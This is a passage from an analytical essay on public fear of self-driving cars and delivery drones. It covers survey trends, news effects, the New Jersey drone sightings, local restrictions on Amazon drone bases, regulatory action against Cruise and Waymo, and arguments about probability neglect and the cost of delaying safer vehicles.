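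The rest of the series is further reason for caution about linking changes in fear to single events. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, more than it rose after the Tempe crash, and no single event obviously explains the fall. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports a 13-point rise from 2022 to 2023, which was also larger than the rise after Tempe. This rise came before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. In the first AAA survey after the Cruise crash, fear was 66%, slightly lower than before.

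Fear did not rise after the Cruise crash, which suggests that serious accidents don't reliably raise it. Perhaps most people whom a crash could frighten were already afraid. Or people may have seen the crash as confirming what they already thought of robotaxis, whereas in 2018 it was news to many of them that the cars could kill. AAA's figures don't show which explanation is right.

About a year after the Tempe crash, 71% of respondents were still afraid. A short-lived reaction to the news would probably have faded by then, so the persistent fear suggests a lasting change in how people saw the technology. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that AAA attributed it to attention to incidents and fear of the unknown. Fear of the unknown can't easily explain the rise between January and May 2018, because the cars had not become less familiar.

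Changes in fear also depend on how many people are undecided. In 2022, 55% of those surveyed were afraid of self-driving cars and 15% would have trusted one, leaving about 30% unsure. In the 2024 survey, 66% were afraid and 25% were unsure, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024), leaving 9% who would trust the car. Fear therefore rose 11 points over those two years, while trust fell 6 points and uncertainty fell about 5. In 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car, according to KQAK's *AAA*, a radio station's summary.

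In October, Broderick (2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming to robotaxis. Separate surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety had found that comfort with them was falling. Drivers in those surveys mentioned malfunction more often than any other concern at every level of automation.

A stronger test would compare people who happened to answer a survey in the days just before an accident with people who answered the same survey just after it, since fewer other events could affect the results. Penmetsa and colleagues (2021) came closer to this by comparing tweets from before and after the fatal crashes of 2018. They found more negative tweets afterwards, but people who tweet about self-driving cars don't represent the public well.

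### What the news selects, and what it does to readers

About 6,000 pedestrians died on American roads in 2018. Herzberg's death got far more news coverage than a typical one, which was defensible because she was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. But readers who judge danger by the number of stories will get the wrong impression of how self-driving cars compare with human drivers.

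Newspapers gave accidents disproportionate coverage long before driverless cars. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers in the 1970s. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Kasperson and colleagues note that people's estimates of the main causes of death match the coverage. That fits the theory that news shapes perception, though editors may also print more of what already interests readers.

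Some coverage of driverless cars is positive. Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser (2021) analyzed German news about autonomous driving and summed up the results in their title, *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*. If American coverage follows the same pattern, most days' stories present the technology as promising, but those that follow a crash make it seem alarming. Neither kind of story usually gives the number of crashes per million miles.

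Experiments can show whether news stories change people's minds, which counting the stories can't. Anania, Rice and colleagues (2018) gave participants in the United States and India either positive or negative information about driverless vehicles. Positive information made people more willing to ride, and negative information made them less willing. The researchers measured the effect right away, so the study doesn't show whether it lasts. Participants also had to pay attention to a message that they might have scrolled past at home.

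In five experiments, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) asked 1,267 participants to judge otherwise identical traffic crashes involving either a self-driving vehicle or a human driver. Participants judged the crash more severe when the vehicle drove itself, whether it injured or killed someone and no matter who had caused it. Even neutral news coverage could therefore leave readers more alarmed by a self-driving crash than by the same crash with a human driver.

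Messages also change as people pass them on. Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) set up several chains of ten people. They gave the first person in each chain information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical, and each person then told the next about it. The messages got shorter and less accurate, and people altered them to fit what they already thought.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran similar chains with balanced information about subjects that people dread a lot or a little. The messages became more negative as people passed them on, especially when the subject was highly dreaded. Showing some people the original balanced text again partway along the chain didn't correct this. Publishing an accurate crash rate may therefore do little once a frightening story has been circulating. However, neither experiment was about autonomous machines, and the dread scores estimated earlier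 for drones and driverless cars were well below the score for nuclear power.

### New Jersey's drone sightings

In late 2024, fear of drones spread across New Jersey and then much of the country, although no drone had hurt anyone. The first reports, on November 18, described unidentified drones near sensitive sites in the state. By November 26, a local newspaper was asking a drone instructor for an explanation. He wrote in DroneLife (2024) that he and his colleagues had seen only the expected kinds of small drones. But national outlets soon picked up the "mystery drone" story.

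On December 3 the FBI opened a tip line for drone sightings, which had received about 5,000 tips by December 14. Fewer than 100 seemed worth following up, FBI officials said on a press call published by the White House (2024). When investigators mapped the sightings, the densest areas matched the approach paths to the Newark, Kennedy and LaGuardia airports, so many people had evidently been watching passenger planes.

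Two days later, four federal agencies said in a joint statement that they had found nothing "anomalous" and no risk to public safety (Thomas, Shalvey and colleagues, 2024, *Drone updates*). They attributed the sightings to lawful drones, police drones, planes, helicopters and stars (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes how officials explained some of the most alarming reports. On November 26, firefighters told a medical helicopter to stay away from a car crash because three drones seemed to be hovering nearby. Flight logs showed three aircraft approaching a small airport almost directly toward the observers, which made them seem to hang in the air. A reported drone spraying gray mist was probably a propeller plane with condensation trailing from its wingtips.

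Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025), in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings*, argue that honest and sensible people can easily mistake distant lights for drones. A distant light at night has no visible shape or size, so what people see depends heavily on what they expect. A plane 50 kilometers away can seem to be over one's own town. The theory explains why people misread the lights but not why the panic began when it did, since planes had been landing at Newark for decades without causing one. Frohlich and colleagues accept that social media, political anxiety and distrust of institutions may explain the timing. Their paper is a commentary, and they didn't test the theory on any witnesses.

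In the *Montclair Drone Study* (2024), researchers at Montclair State University tracked posts and web searches about the drones from November 26 to December 13. Fear was the most common of six emotions in more than 170,000 social media posts. The university's headline said that nearly half of social media users were afraid of the sightings, but the posts can't show that, because people who recognized a plane had little reason to post about it.

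News coverage was only one influence on the drone panic, and its effect is hard to separate from that of officials' actions. Reason calls the panic a "self-inflicted crisis" and points to the FBI's public request for tips, after which the media reported flights near Donald Trump's golf club as if they were aimed at him. Asking people to report drones does make them look for drones, but the FBI said that police had requested the tip line because callers were already overwhelming 911 centers. The FBI's appeal may have enlarged the scare without starting it.

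Officials also gave the public mixed signals. The day after President Joe Biden said there was "nothing nefarious" in the sky, the Federal Aviation Administration banned drones over large parts of New Jersey. Members of Congress disputed the White House's explanations, and one spoke of an Iranian "mothership" off the coast. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that week, 78% of Americans thought the government was withholding information, and more than half saw the drones as a threat. The government did have flight maps that explained several sightings, and Reason plausibly argues that publishing them would have calmed people.

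The fear also put people in danger. The helicopter that stayed away was meant to pick up people injured in a crash. Frohlich and colleagues cite a report that laser strikes on pilots in New Jersey rose 269% from the previous year, as people aimed at what they thought were drones. Officials had to ask the public to stop shooting into the air.

Trained security staff did see drones over two military sites, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle, and the Defense Department said it didn't know who was flying them. The War Zone, which reviewed thousands of pages of police reports and emails, found some sightings that planes and planets don't easily explain. Trained observers can be wrong, though. The White House concluded that a Coast Guard crew had mistaken jets for drones. A year later, The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the full explanation was still unclear.

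The New Jersey episode has limited relevance to delivery drones, because people were afraid of spying or attack by unknown operators, and a parcel drone with a company's name on it might not cause the same reaction. Still, it shows that public fear can grow without an accident, and that the number of reported sightings can depend more on how many people are watching the sky than on how many drones are flying.

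### Promises that ordinary faults can disappoint

Companies can also damage trust by promising too much. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, has warned that promotional claims raise people's expectations, so that ordinary faults then disappoint them. If a robotaxi stops in the wrong lane, people who expected a nearly perfect machine may conclude that the company was lying, even though they would have shrugged off the same mistake had they expected occasional errors.

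The public has expected a lot from self-driving cars. Insurance Journal reported that 55% of people in AAA's 2019 survey thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. Four years later, 22% expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet. This mistaken belief is dangerous because a driver who holds it may stop watching the road.

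Amazon's 2026 announcement could cause the same problem. It describes drones that watch for obstacles like "a trained pilot" and operate safely "even in unexpected situations." In the Huntington Woods crash on November 20, one of these drones flew into a cable just after a delivery. The parcel in the pool didn't break a safety promise, because Amazon says only that its drones check for people, pets and vehicles before a drop, but customers seldom read promises closely enough to notice this.

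The evidence that disappointment causes much of the public's fear is weak. If disappointment were a major cause, the people who once expected the most should have lost the most trust, and testing that would require following the same people over several years. The AAA Foundation's panel partly supports the theory, because about half of the drivers who had once preferred self-driving cars later chose less automation. But the foundation didn't ask whether broken promises had changed their minds. The theory also doesn't easily explain why fear fell by 15 points in 2017, when companies were making some of their boldest predictions.

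Saying less also has a drawback, because without publicity people might never learn that a safer way to travel exists. A sensible compromise would be for companies to publish their failures next to their successes, as Waymo partly does with its crash data, and to give dates only for services they are about to launch.

Coverage of faults can also be accurate and useful, even when it frightens people. After Herzberg's death, anyone who suspected a deeper problem with Uber's testing was right, because the car's software wasn't prepared for a pedestrian in the middle of the road. A media report of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus prompted the federal investigation that preceded the company's December 2025 recall. A table of crashes would not have included that incident, because the car didn't hit anybody.

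Reporting matters even more for delivery drones, because much of what outsiders know about Amazon's accidents comes from residents' videos and local news. Without these sources, the drones would look safer than they are. But news coverage can't establish how often accidents happen, because reporters can't count the flights without one.

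## Towns and regulators that restricted the machines

In October 2026 residents of Westborough, Massachusetts, voted to restrict drone deliveries that hadn't yet begun. The next month California barred Waymo from its freeways, although the company's cars crash far less often than human drivers. People near drone bases have complained more about noise than about crashes, and California was worried about a fault that isn't included in crash figures, so these decisions don't necessarily show that people ignored the measured risks out of fear.

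### Why towns regulate launch sites

American towns can't simply ban drones from flying over them. Federal law puts the airspace under national control, and the FAA decides which aircraft may use it and how. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a Burbank, California, ordinance that banned late-night jet takeoffs, because Congress had left aircraft noise to federal agencies.

A federal judge reached a similar result for drones in 2017, striking down a rule in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned them from flying below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission. The FAA generally required small drones to stay below 400 feet, so the two rules together left drone owners almost nowhere to fly.

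Towns control land use, so they can decide whether a warehouse parking lot may become a drone launch site. Amazon's drones deliver within about 7.5 miles of their base, so a town that keeps out the base may keep out most of the flights. Kaye (2026), in *For Drone Deliveries in Flight*, reports that Westborough and North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, have moved to restrict or prohibit launch pads and drone operations. Other places have adjusted their noise or zoning codes, and some have left the matter to the FAA.

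Zoning is poorly suited to restricting drone deliveries because a base can serve an area much larger than the town that approves it. A delivery radius of 7.5 miles covers about 177 square miles, far more than most towns. Amazon's proposed base in Westborough would have served an area reaching into 15 neighboring municipalities, according to Gehr (2026), in *After backlash, Amazon withdraws plans for drone deliveries*, but the application went to Westborough's Planning Board. The neighbors would have had drone flights without a vote on the site. Westborough's zoning also can't stop a nearby town from approving a base whose drones fly over Westborough.

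### Canberra and Texas

Canberra, the Australian capital, had one of the first long disputes over delivery drones. Wing began delivering food and coffee to homes in the suburb of Bonython in July 2018. Noise was the main complaint. Some neighbors compared the sound to a chainsaw and said it upset their dogs and drove away birds. Neighbors also raised concerns about privacy and safety, and some formed a group called Bonython Against Drones.

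The local legislature opened an inquiry that November and reported in July 2019. Its members heard about noise, wildlife, privacy and the confusion over who was in charge. They could do little about the flights, because aviation in Australia is also a federal matter.

In April 2019, before the inquiry had finished, the federal Civil Aviation Safety Authority let Wing start a commercial service in the north of the city, beginning with about 100 homes. The drones had to avoid crowds and main roads, and could fly only at certain hours. Residents' main complaint was noise, which fell outside the authority's main job of ensuring safety. Later that year the federal infrastructure department concluded that Australia's aircraft-noise rules applied to delivery drones after all. By then Wing had developed a quieter drone and moved its base to an industrial area.

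The worry about wildlife had some basis. In 2021, Wing suspended deliveries to one Canberra suburb after ravens attacked its drones during nesting season.

In 2024 Amazon asked the FAA to let it raise its limit on drone flights in College Station, Texas, from 200 a day to 469. Residents had complained about the noise, and the mayor wrote to the agency to object. The city manager said the city's own tests had recorded between 47 and 61 decibels. Amazon left College Station in 2025.

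In 2026 the complaints moved to Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas* (Schlosser, 2026) describes people near a large Amazon warehouse as the most affected by the company's expansion, and quotes the comparison "It's like a beehive up there." Although an Amazon drone had hit an apartment building in Richardson in February, the complaints that made the national news seven months later were about noise.

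Richardson's residents had less power to restrict drones than Westborough's did. Since 2017, Texas law has largely prevented cities from regulating how drones operate, in addition to the federal limits on local regulation.

### How loud and how often

A decibel figure for a drone means little without the distance at which it was measured. *City council votes on drone moratorium request* (Quinn, 2026) puts the noise of Amazon's MK30 at around 68 decibels, about the level of a busy restaurant, but gives no distance. In the open, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the figure applied 10 feet from the drone, a person 200 feet below it would hear about 42 decibels, which is quieter than an ordinary conversation. If it applied 200 feet below, the drone would produce about 92 decibels at 13 feet, its height when it drops a parcel. Both results are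 only rough guides, because drones also sound different in cruise and in a hover.

Amazon's own comparison, to a window fan on low, has the same weakness, because a fan is much louder from across the room than from across the street.

The number of flights matters at least as much. Quinn says communities with drone delivery have reported up to 1,000 flights a day. Each drone goes out and comes back, so that would mean 2,000 passes near the base, or one about every 22 seconds over a 12-hour day. If the flights spread evenly over eight directions, a street under one route would have a drone overhead about every three minutes.

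Most bases are probably quieter. Amazon had 16 active American sites in October, according to Kaye, and its drones were making nearly 6,000 flights a day in November. If none of the sites had closed, that averages at most 375 flights a day per site. Christiansburg, where 87% of people surveyed liked the idea of drone delivery, had about eight orders a day. So residents of Christiansburg and Richardson could both be describing their experience accurately.

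The FAA's way of measuring noise helps to explain why residents and regulators talk past each other. The agency averages sound energy over 24 hours, with a 10-decibel penalty for noise at night, and usually treats 65 decibels as the threshold for a significant problem near homes. Suppose a drone made a steady 60 decibels outside somebody's window from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., without a single pause. The daily average would be:

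60 + 10 × log₁₀(15/24) ≈ 58 decibels

That is still below the threshold, so an environmental review could find no significant noise on a street where residents find it too noisy to sit outside. The method was a reasonable way to compare homes around airports, which have fewer and much louder flights, but it is poorly suited to a service that flies past every three minutes. The agency's decibel measure gives less weight to very low and very high pitches, but the method adds no penalty for a steady whine, which can annoy people more than other sounds at the same level.

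### Two places that acted first

Amazon wanted to add drone launch and landing facilities to its existing warehouse in Westborough, which would have been the first drone-delivery hub in Massachusetts. In October, with no delivery drones operating in the town, residents overwhelmingly approved a bylaw aimed at restricting the service, CBS News reported in *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries*.

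Accidents were among the objections, but not obviously the main one. Gehr, who works for the association that represents the state's towns and cities, lists public safety, zoning, environmental effects and quality of life. The resident in Adams (2026), *Bezos Humiliated as Small Town Grounds His Drone Dreams*, warned of a "drone highway," a complaint more about the number of drones than about crashes. State lawmakers also took up the residents' concerns, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers urge Amazon to address "serious concerns" about drone delivery plan*.

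Amazon asked on October 30 to withdraw its application "without prejudice," which leaves it free to apply again. The association had written to the company two days earlier, calling for a full review. Amazon plans to submit a revised project, according to CBS News' *Amazon withdraws controversial drone delivery plan in Central Massachusetts town for now*. State senator John Velis plans to refile a drone bill in January, this time with rules for commercial delivery, and argues that towns can act in the meantime (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Velis to refile drone bill, says towns can act until state does* (2026)).

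On October 14, the city council of Portland, Oregon, voted 11 to 0, with one member absent, to consider a moratorium on building drone facilities. State rules required at least 45 days' notice before a vote on the moratorium itself. Amazon had applied for a permit to build a drone base at its warehouse in North Portland, and had canceled its first meeting with city officials the day before the October 14 vote.

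In early December, Portland's city council was about to vote on an emergency moratorium intended to prevent "public harm" from unregulated delivery drone sites, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026). Neighbors had raised concerns about noise, privacy and environmental harm, and pointed to the experience of people in Texas. The Bird Alliance of Oregon told the council that the drones' noise and shadows can harm birds. The councilors who proposed the moratorium said the city code had nothing about drones and the measure would give them time to write rules.

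Neither place had local accident figures, noise measurements or delivery totals, because no drone delivery service operated there. Their evidence came from other towns, and the complaints they heard came from the busiest and unhappiest ones. Richardson's experience shows what can happen near a large base, but not how many people there dislike the drones or how many would miss them.

The best argument for acting early is that a mistaken pause is much easier to correct than a mistaken approval. This argument depends little on how dangerous drones are. Jessica Marquez, who represented a neighborhood association at the Portland meeting, told councilors that voting for the resolution had almost no downside, while an approved operation would be hard to undo and would set a precedent for every later company. That seems right as far as it goes, since a city can lift a pause whenever it likes, but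 once a company has built a base and hired people, closing it means lost jobs and probably a lawsuit.

A moratorium denies the service to people who would have found it useful, and they seldom come to meetings because they don't yet know what they are missing. It also produces no local evidence, so the city may know little more at the end than at the start. Portland could learn more from a small trial with a limit on daily flights like the one at Darlington, published noise measurements and an expiry date. A company would then have to persuade people who had heard its drones. Amazon might not want to build a base on those terms. The FAA might also object to a city capping flights, so the company would probably have to agree to the limit voluntarily.

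### Cruise's incomplete account

California had already restricted the driverless-car company Cruise three years before it acted against Waymo. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco over the city's objections. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) got the company to halve its fleet.

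On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her before stopping. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally safe after a crash. The woman was still under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise met with the DMV. The department later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned of it from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, lawyers hired by the company concluded that its staff had meant to show all of it but that a poor internet connection had interfered. They also found that the staff had relied on the video instead of telling officials what had happened.

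On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

The accident was serious in itself, and it differed from the fatal crashes that have involved Waymo's cars. Another driver caused the first impact, but the dragging was the machine's own error, in a situation that any car in the fleet could encounter again. If the company had reported the accident honestly, it might still have faced a recall and had to run a smaller fleet. It lost permission to run any car without a safety driver in good part because its account was incomplete.

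That was a reasonable response, because regulators depend on operators to tell them about crashes. If a company leaves out the worst part of its best-known accident, officials have to wonder what it left out about the hundreds of incidents that nobody filmed. One incomplete account can therefore lower confidence in the company's whole record, and more safe miles don't restore that confidence, because the company reports those too.

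### Waymo in the work zones

Waymo's trouble in California began with a fault that it reported itself, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11 and 19, 2026, in six events in Phoenix, its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognize the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

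Waymo stopped freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By June 29 all its driverless cars had new software meant to recognize work zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. According to Waymo's report, freeway driving began to resume on June 25, but Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them, often so a crew can clear the road ahead. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

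On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any of the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called this operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries. It nonetheless restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

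### A hazard without a crash

The DMV's order is consistent with Waymo's crash record. The order concerns freeways, while nearly all of the 271 million miles in the record were driven on other roads. The record also provides little evidence about rare errors, such as driving into a work zone.

The absence of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Waymo's recall report describes 13 entries into work zones in April and May without mentioning a collision, and there were three more in November. If each entry had a 17% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 16 entries (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker still because the entries weren't independent. They happened on only four dates, and cars entering the same closure on the same night meet much the same workers and equipment. Four nights without a collision are compatible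 with a collision rate of about one night in two.

A chance much smaller than 17% would also be enough to make the cars more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a good comparison, but suppose it had driven 20 million, and human drivers would have one fatal crash per 100 million, or 0.2 over the same distance. Sixteen entries with a 1-in-80 chance each of killing somebody would also add up to 0.2, so Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers even if they never caused a death in any other way. Nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below 1 in 80. It depends on whether anyone was working in the lane, how fast the car was going and whether it would have seen them in time.

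KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also acted because the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The first entries into closed lanes had revealed a software fault, and the later ones showed that it was not fully fixed, though Waymo had believed it was. Since every car runs much the same software, several could enter the next closed lane at once, as had already happened in May and November.

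The people in danger also hadn't agreed to the risk. A passenger can decide that a Waymo is safer than an Uber, but a road worker standing behind traffic cones can't choose which cars drive past.

There are fair objections to the order. Human drivers also enter work zones, sometimes drunk and at high speed, and Waymo's cars may do so less often per mile. The DMV didn't give a rate for either group. Under the ban, some passengers will ride in Waymo's cars on city streets, which have more intersections and pedestrians, and others will take the freeway with a human driver. If Waymo's freeway driving was otherwise much better than human drivers', the order could cause more injuries than it prevents. The DMV may also have moved faster because the video from Interstate 280 had spread widely, although its stated reason was the construction zones.

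On balance the order still looks reasonable, mainly because it is narrow. It applies only to freeways and ends when Waymo can show that its cars respond properly to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Cruise, by contrast, had lost all its driverless permits. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing (2026) describes a rule update in April 2026, between the two cases, that gave the DMV new enforcement tools. These may have made a partial restriction easier. A regulator who had to choose between a full suspension and no action would have found it much harder to justify acting against Waymo.

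"Hazard" was also a better word than "risk", because a car moving at speed among road workers is certainly a hazard, and the DMV didn't claim to know how often it would kill someone. "Imminent" is harder to defend, since months had passed between the two sets of entries, but any freeway trip could have led to another.

### New York's drivers

New York is the clearest case of opposition based on economic interest. State law required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so Waymo couldn't run a driverless service there. In August 2025 New York City let the company test its cars with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited commercial service in the state outside the city. Drivers' unions and the taxi trade opposed Waymo, and in February Hochul withdrew the proposal, saying it didn't have enough support.

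The city's taxi drivers had good reason to take the threat seriously. A medallion, the permit to operate a yellow cab, sold for more than $1 million in 2014. Prices then collapsed as Uber and Lyft took passengers away, and many owner-drivers owed far more than their medallions were worth. They had heard app companies promise a better ride before, and the city's exclusion from the first proposal was little comfort if later ones might include it.

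A lower crash rate might even strengthen drivers' objection that robotaxis threaten their livelihoods, because a safer robotaxi is a stronger competitor. Drivers can also doubt that the cars are safe, and campaigners against any new machine have a motive to mention accidents, which worry people whose jobs are not at risk. But the failure of Hochul's plan is poor evidence of how much New Yorkers fear a crash, because organized groups who stand to lose their livelihoods usually put more pressure on legislators than passengers who might save a few minutes.

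People who accept every figure Waymo publishes can still reasonably disagree about whether the state should protect these jobs. Drivers who lost their jobs would be worse off even if the public as a whole gained.

### Sorting the objections

| Case | Objections on record | What happened | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 2018–2019 | Noise, animals, privacy, safety | Inquiry; federal approval with conditions | Noise |
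| Richardson, 2026 | Noise | Residents protested after flights began | Noise |
| Westborough, 2026 | Safety, zoning, environment, quality of life | Bylaw; Amazon withdrew for now | Several harms together |
| Portland, 2026 | Noise, privacy, birds | Council opened the way to a moratorium; Amazon paused | Noise, privacy and lack of rules |
| Cruise, 2023 | Dragging of a pedestrian; incomplete account | State suspended driverless permits | Accidents and distrust |
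| Waymo, 2026 | Work-zone entries; traffic break | State barred it from freeways | Accidents that might happen |
| New York, 2026 | Loss of work and income | Governor withdrew her proposal | Economic interest |

There is less data on drone accidents, yet accidents were not the main issue in any of the four drone disputes. Both California cases were about safety, even though one involved the operator with the best safety record.

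The law partly explains the reasons that towns and regulators gave for their restrictions. The FAA regulates aviation safety, so if a town restricts drones because they might crash, a court may strike the rule down. A rule based on land use and quality of life is much easier to defend. Opponents with a good lawyer will therefore emphasize noise and zoning, even if their main fear is that an 80-pound aircraft will crash where their children play. The DMV, by contrast, licenses cars for safety and can't suspend a permit to save taxi drivers' jobs. The recorded reasons partly reflect what each body was allowed to use as grounds, so the drone disputes probably understate fear of accidents.

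The complaints in Canberra and Richardson probably don't understate concern about safety by much. In Christiansburg, where researchers asked an open question and nothing legal was at stake, noise also came up more often than safety. Residents of Canberra and Richardson were complaining about something they heard every day, while very few people anywhere have seen a delivery drone crash.

Distrust also plays a part in cases that are mainly about other concerns. Kaye reports that some officials acted early because they regretted being slow with earlier technologies, including e-scooters, ride-hailing, data centers and license-plate cameras. CBS News's headline about the Westborough vote included the phrase "Like David and Goliath," which refers to a large company's power over a small town. That power would be the same even if the drones never fell.

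### Places where nothing happened

These cases drew attention because people fought over them, so they can't show how common opposition is. Amazon planned to reach 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, and Walmart announced in November that it would expand its service with Zipline to 300 sites. Kaye names only three places that have restricted launch sites or are considering it. She doesn't offer a complete list, and some of the planned services hadn't begun, so dividing three by 500 would be meaningless. Still, a reader who knew only about Westborough, Portland and Richardson would overestimate the average town's opposition.

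Some services have started with much less conflict. Wing began delivering in Logan, a city near Brisbane, in September 2019, months after the Canberra inquiry reported. Two years later it had made more than 100,000 deliveries worldwide, over half of them in Logan, and had met far less opposition there than in Bonython. This may be because the company had a quieter drone by then and had learned from its first attempt. Christiansburg's service also began in 2019, with few flights and a local university involved from the beginning.

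People sometimes stay quiet for reasons other than approval. They may not have noticed a service with eight flights a day, or may not know whom to complain to. Sometimes their local government has no power to act. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2017 that stopped its cities from regulating driverless cars, so Austin's council couldn't have banned Waymo however worried its residents were. San Francisco's officials objected loudly to robotaxis in 2023, but the state approved the expansion.

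A loud dispute may also involve only a few people. Eleven votes on a city council and a packed town meeting don't measure what everyone else thinks. Complaints per thousand flights, collected the same way at every drone base, would be more informative because they would show whether Richardson is typical of a busy site or only the one that reporters visited.

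## Is the public making a mistake?

People who accuse the public of overreacting are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. People should accept a machine according to how much physical harm it is likely to do, weighed against its benefits.
2. Autonomous machines do less harm than what they replace, and are at least as useful.
3. The public rejects them anyway.
4. So the public is making a mistake.

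Good evidence supports the second premise for injuries involving Waymo's cars, but the premise is unproven for deaths, for Tesla, and for drones compared with vans. It also depends on which trip the machine replaces, since a robotaxi prevents more harm by replacing a drunk driver's trip than a bus trip.

The third premise is too broad. Many people who feel uneasy about driverless cars would still allow them, and Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua. The case that the public is mistaken is therefore strongest for people who want Waymo banned because they think its cars injure more people than human drivers do. For everyone else, it depends mostly on the first premise, which scholars of risk have debated for decades.

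### When fear ignores the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein provides much of the psychological case that the public is making a mistake. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when people feel strongly about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to misjudge the odds, because someone who neglects probability may know the odds and hardly use them.

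His clearest evidence is an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered roughly 70 times too much.

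Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly, but by only 81% when he described it gruesomely. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Probability neglect may help explain why people in the South Korean taxi experiment stayed more afraid of the self-driving taxi even when it was much safer. Sunstein describes a similar result for investments, where the odds of a loss changed how much people would pay but hardly changed how much they worried.

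The same habit can make people too calm. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over a lifetime of 50,000 trips, that one-in-4-million chance adds up to about one in 80.

Misplaced caution can also kill. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser give the example of people who drive because they are afraid to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people avoided planes.

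Refusing a Waymo could do similar harm, though much less for each person. By the company's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, taking a five-mile trip with an average driver instead adds about a 1 in 65,000 chance of an injury crash. One person can reasonably ignore a difference that small, but if half a million people a week made the same choice, there would be about eight more injury crashes every week. Sunstein argues that regulators have to take such a risk seriously even when an individual can sensibly treat it as zero.

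### Lives lost by waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, tried to estimate how many people would die if regulators waited for nearly perfect self-driving cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates how many road deaths would follow from assumptions supplied by the user. These include how fast people adopt autonomous cars, how much the cars improve, whether human-driven cars also get safer, and whether people travel more.

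RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before they go on sale |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

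Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario Kalra and Groves tried, and over the short term in most of them.

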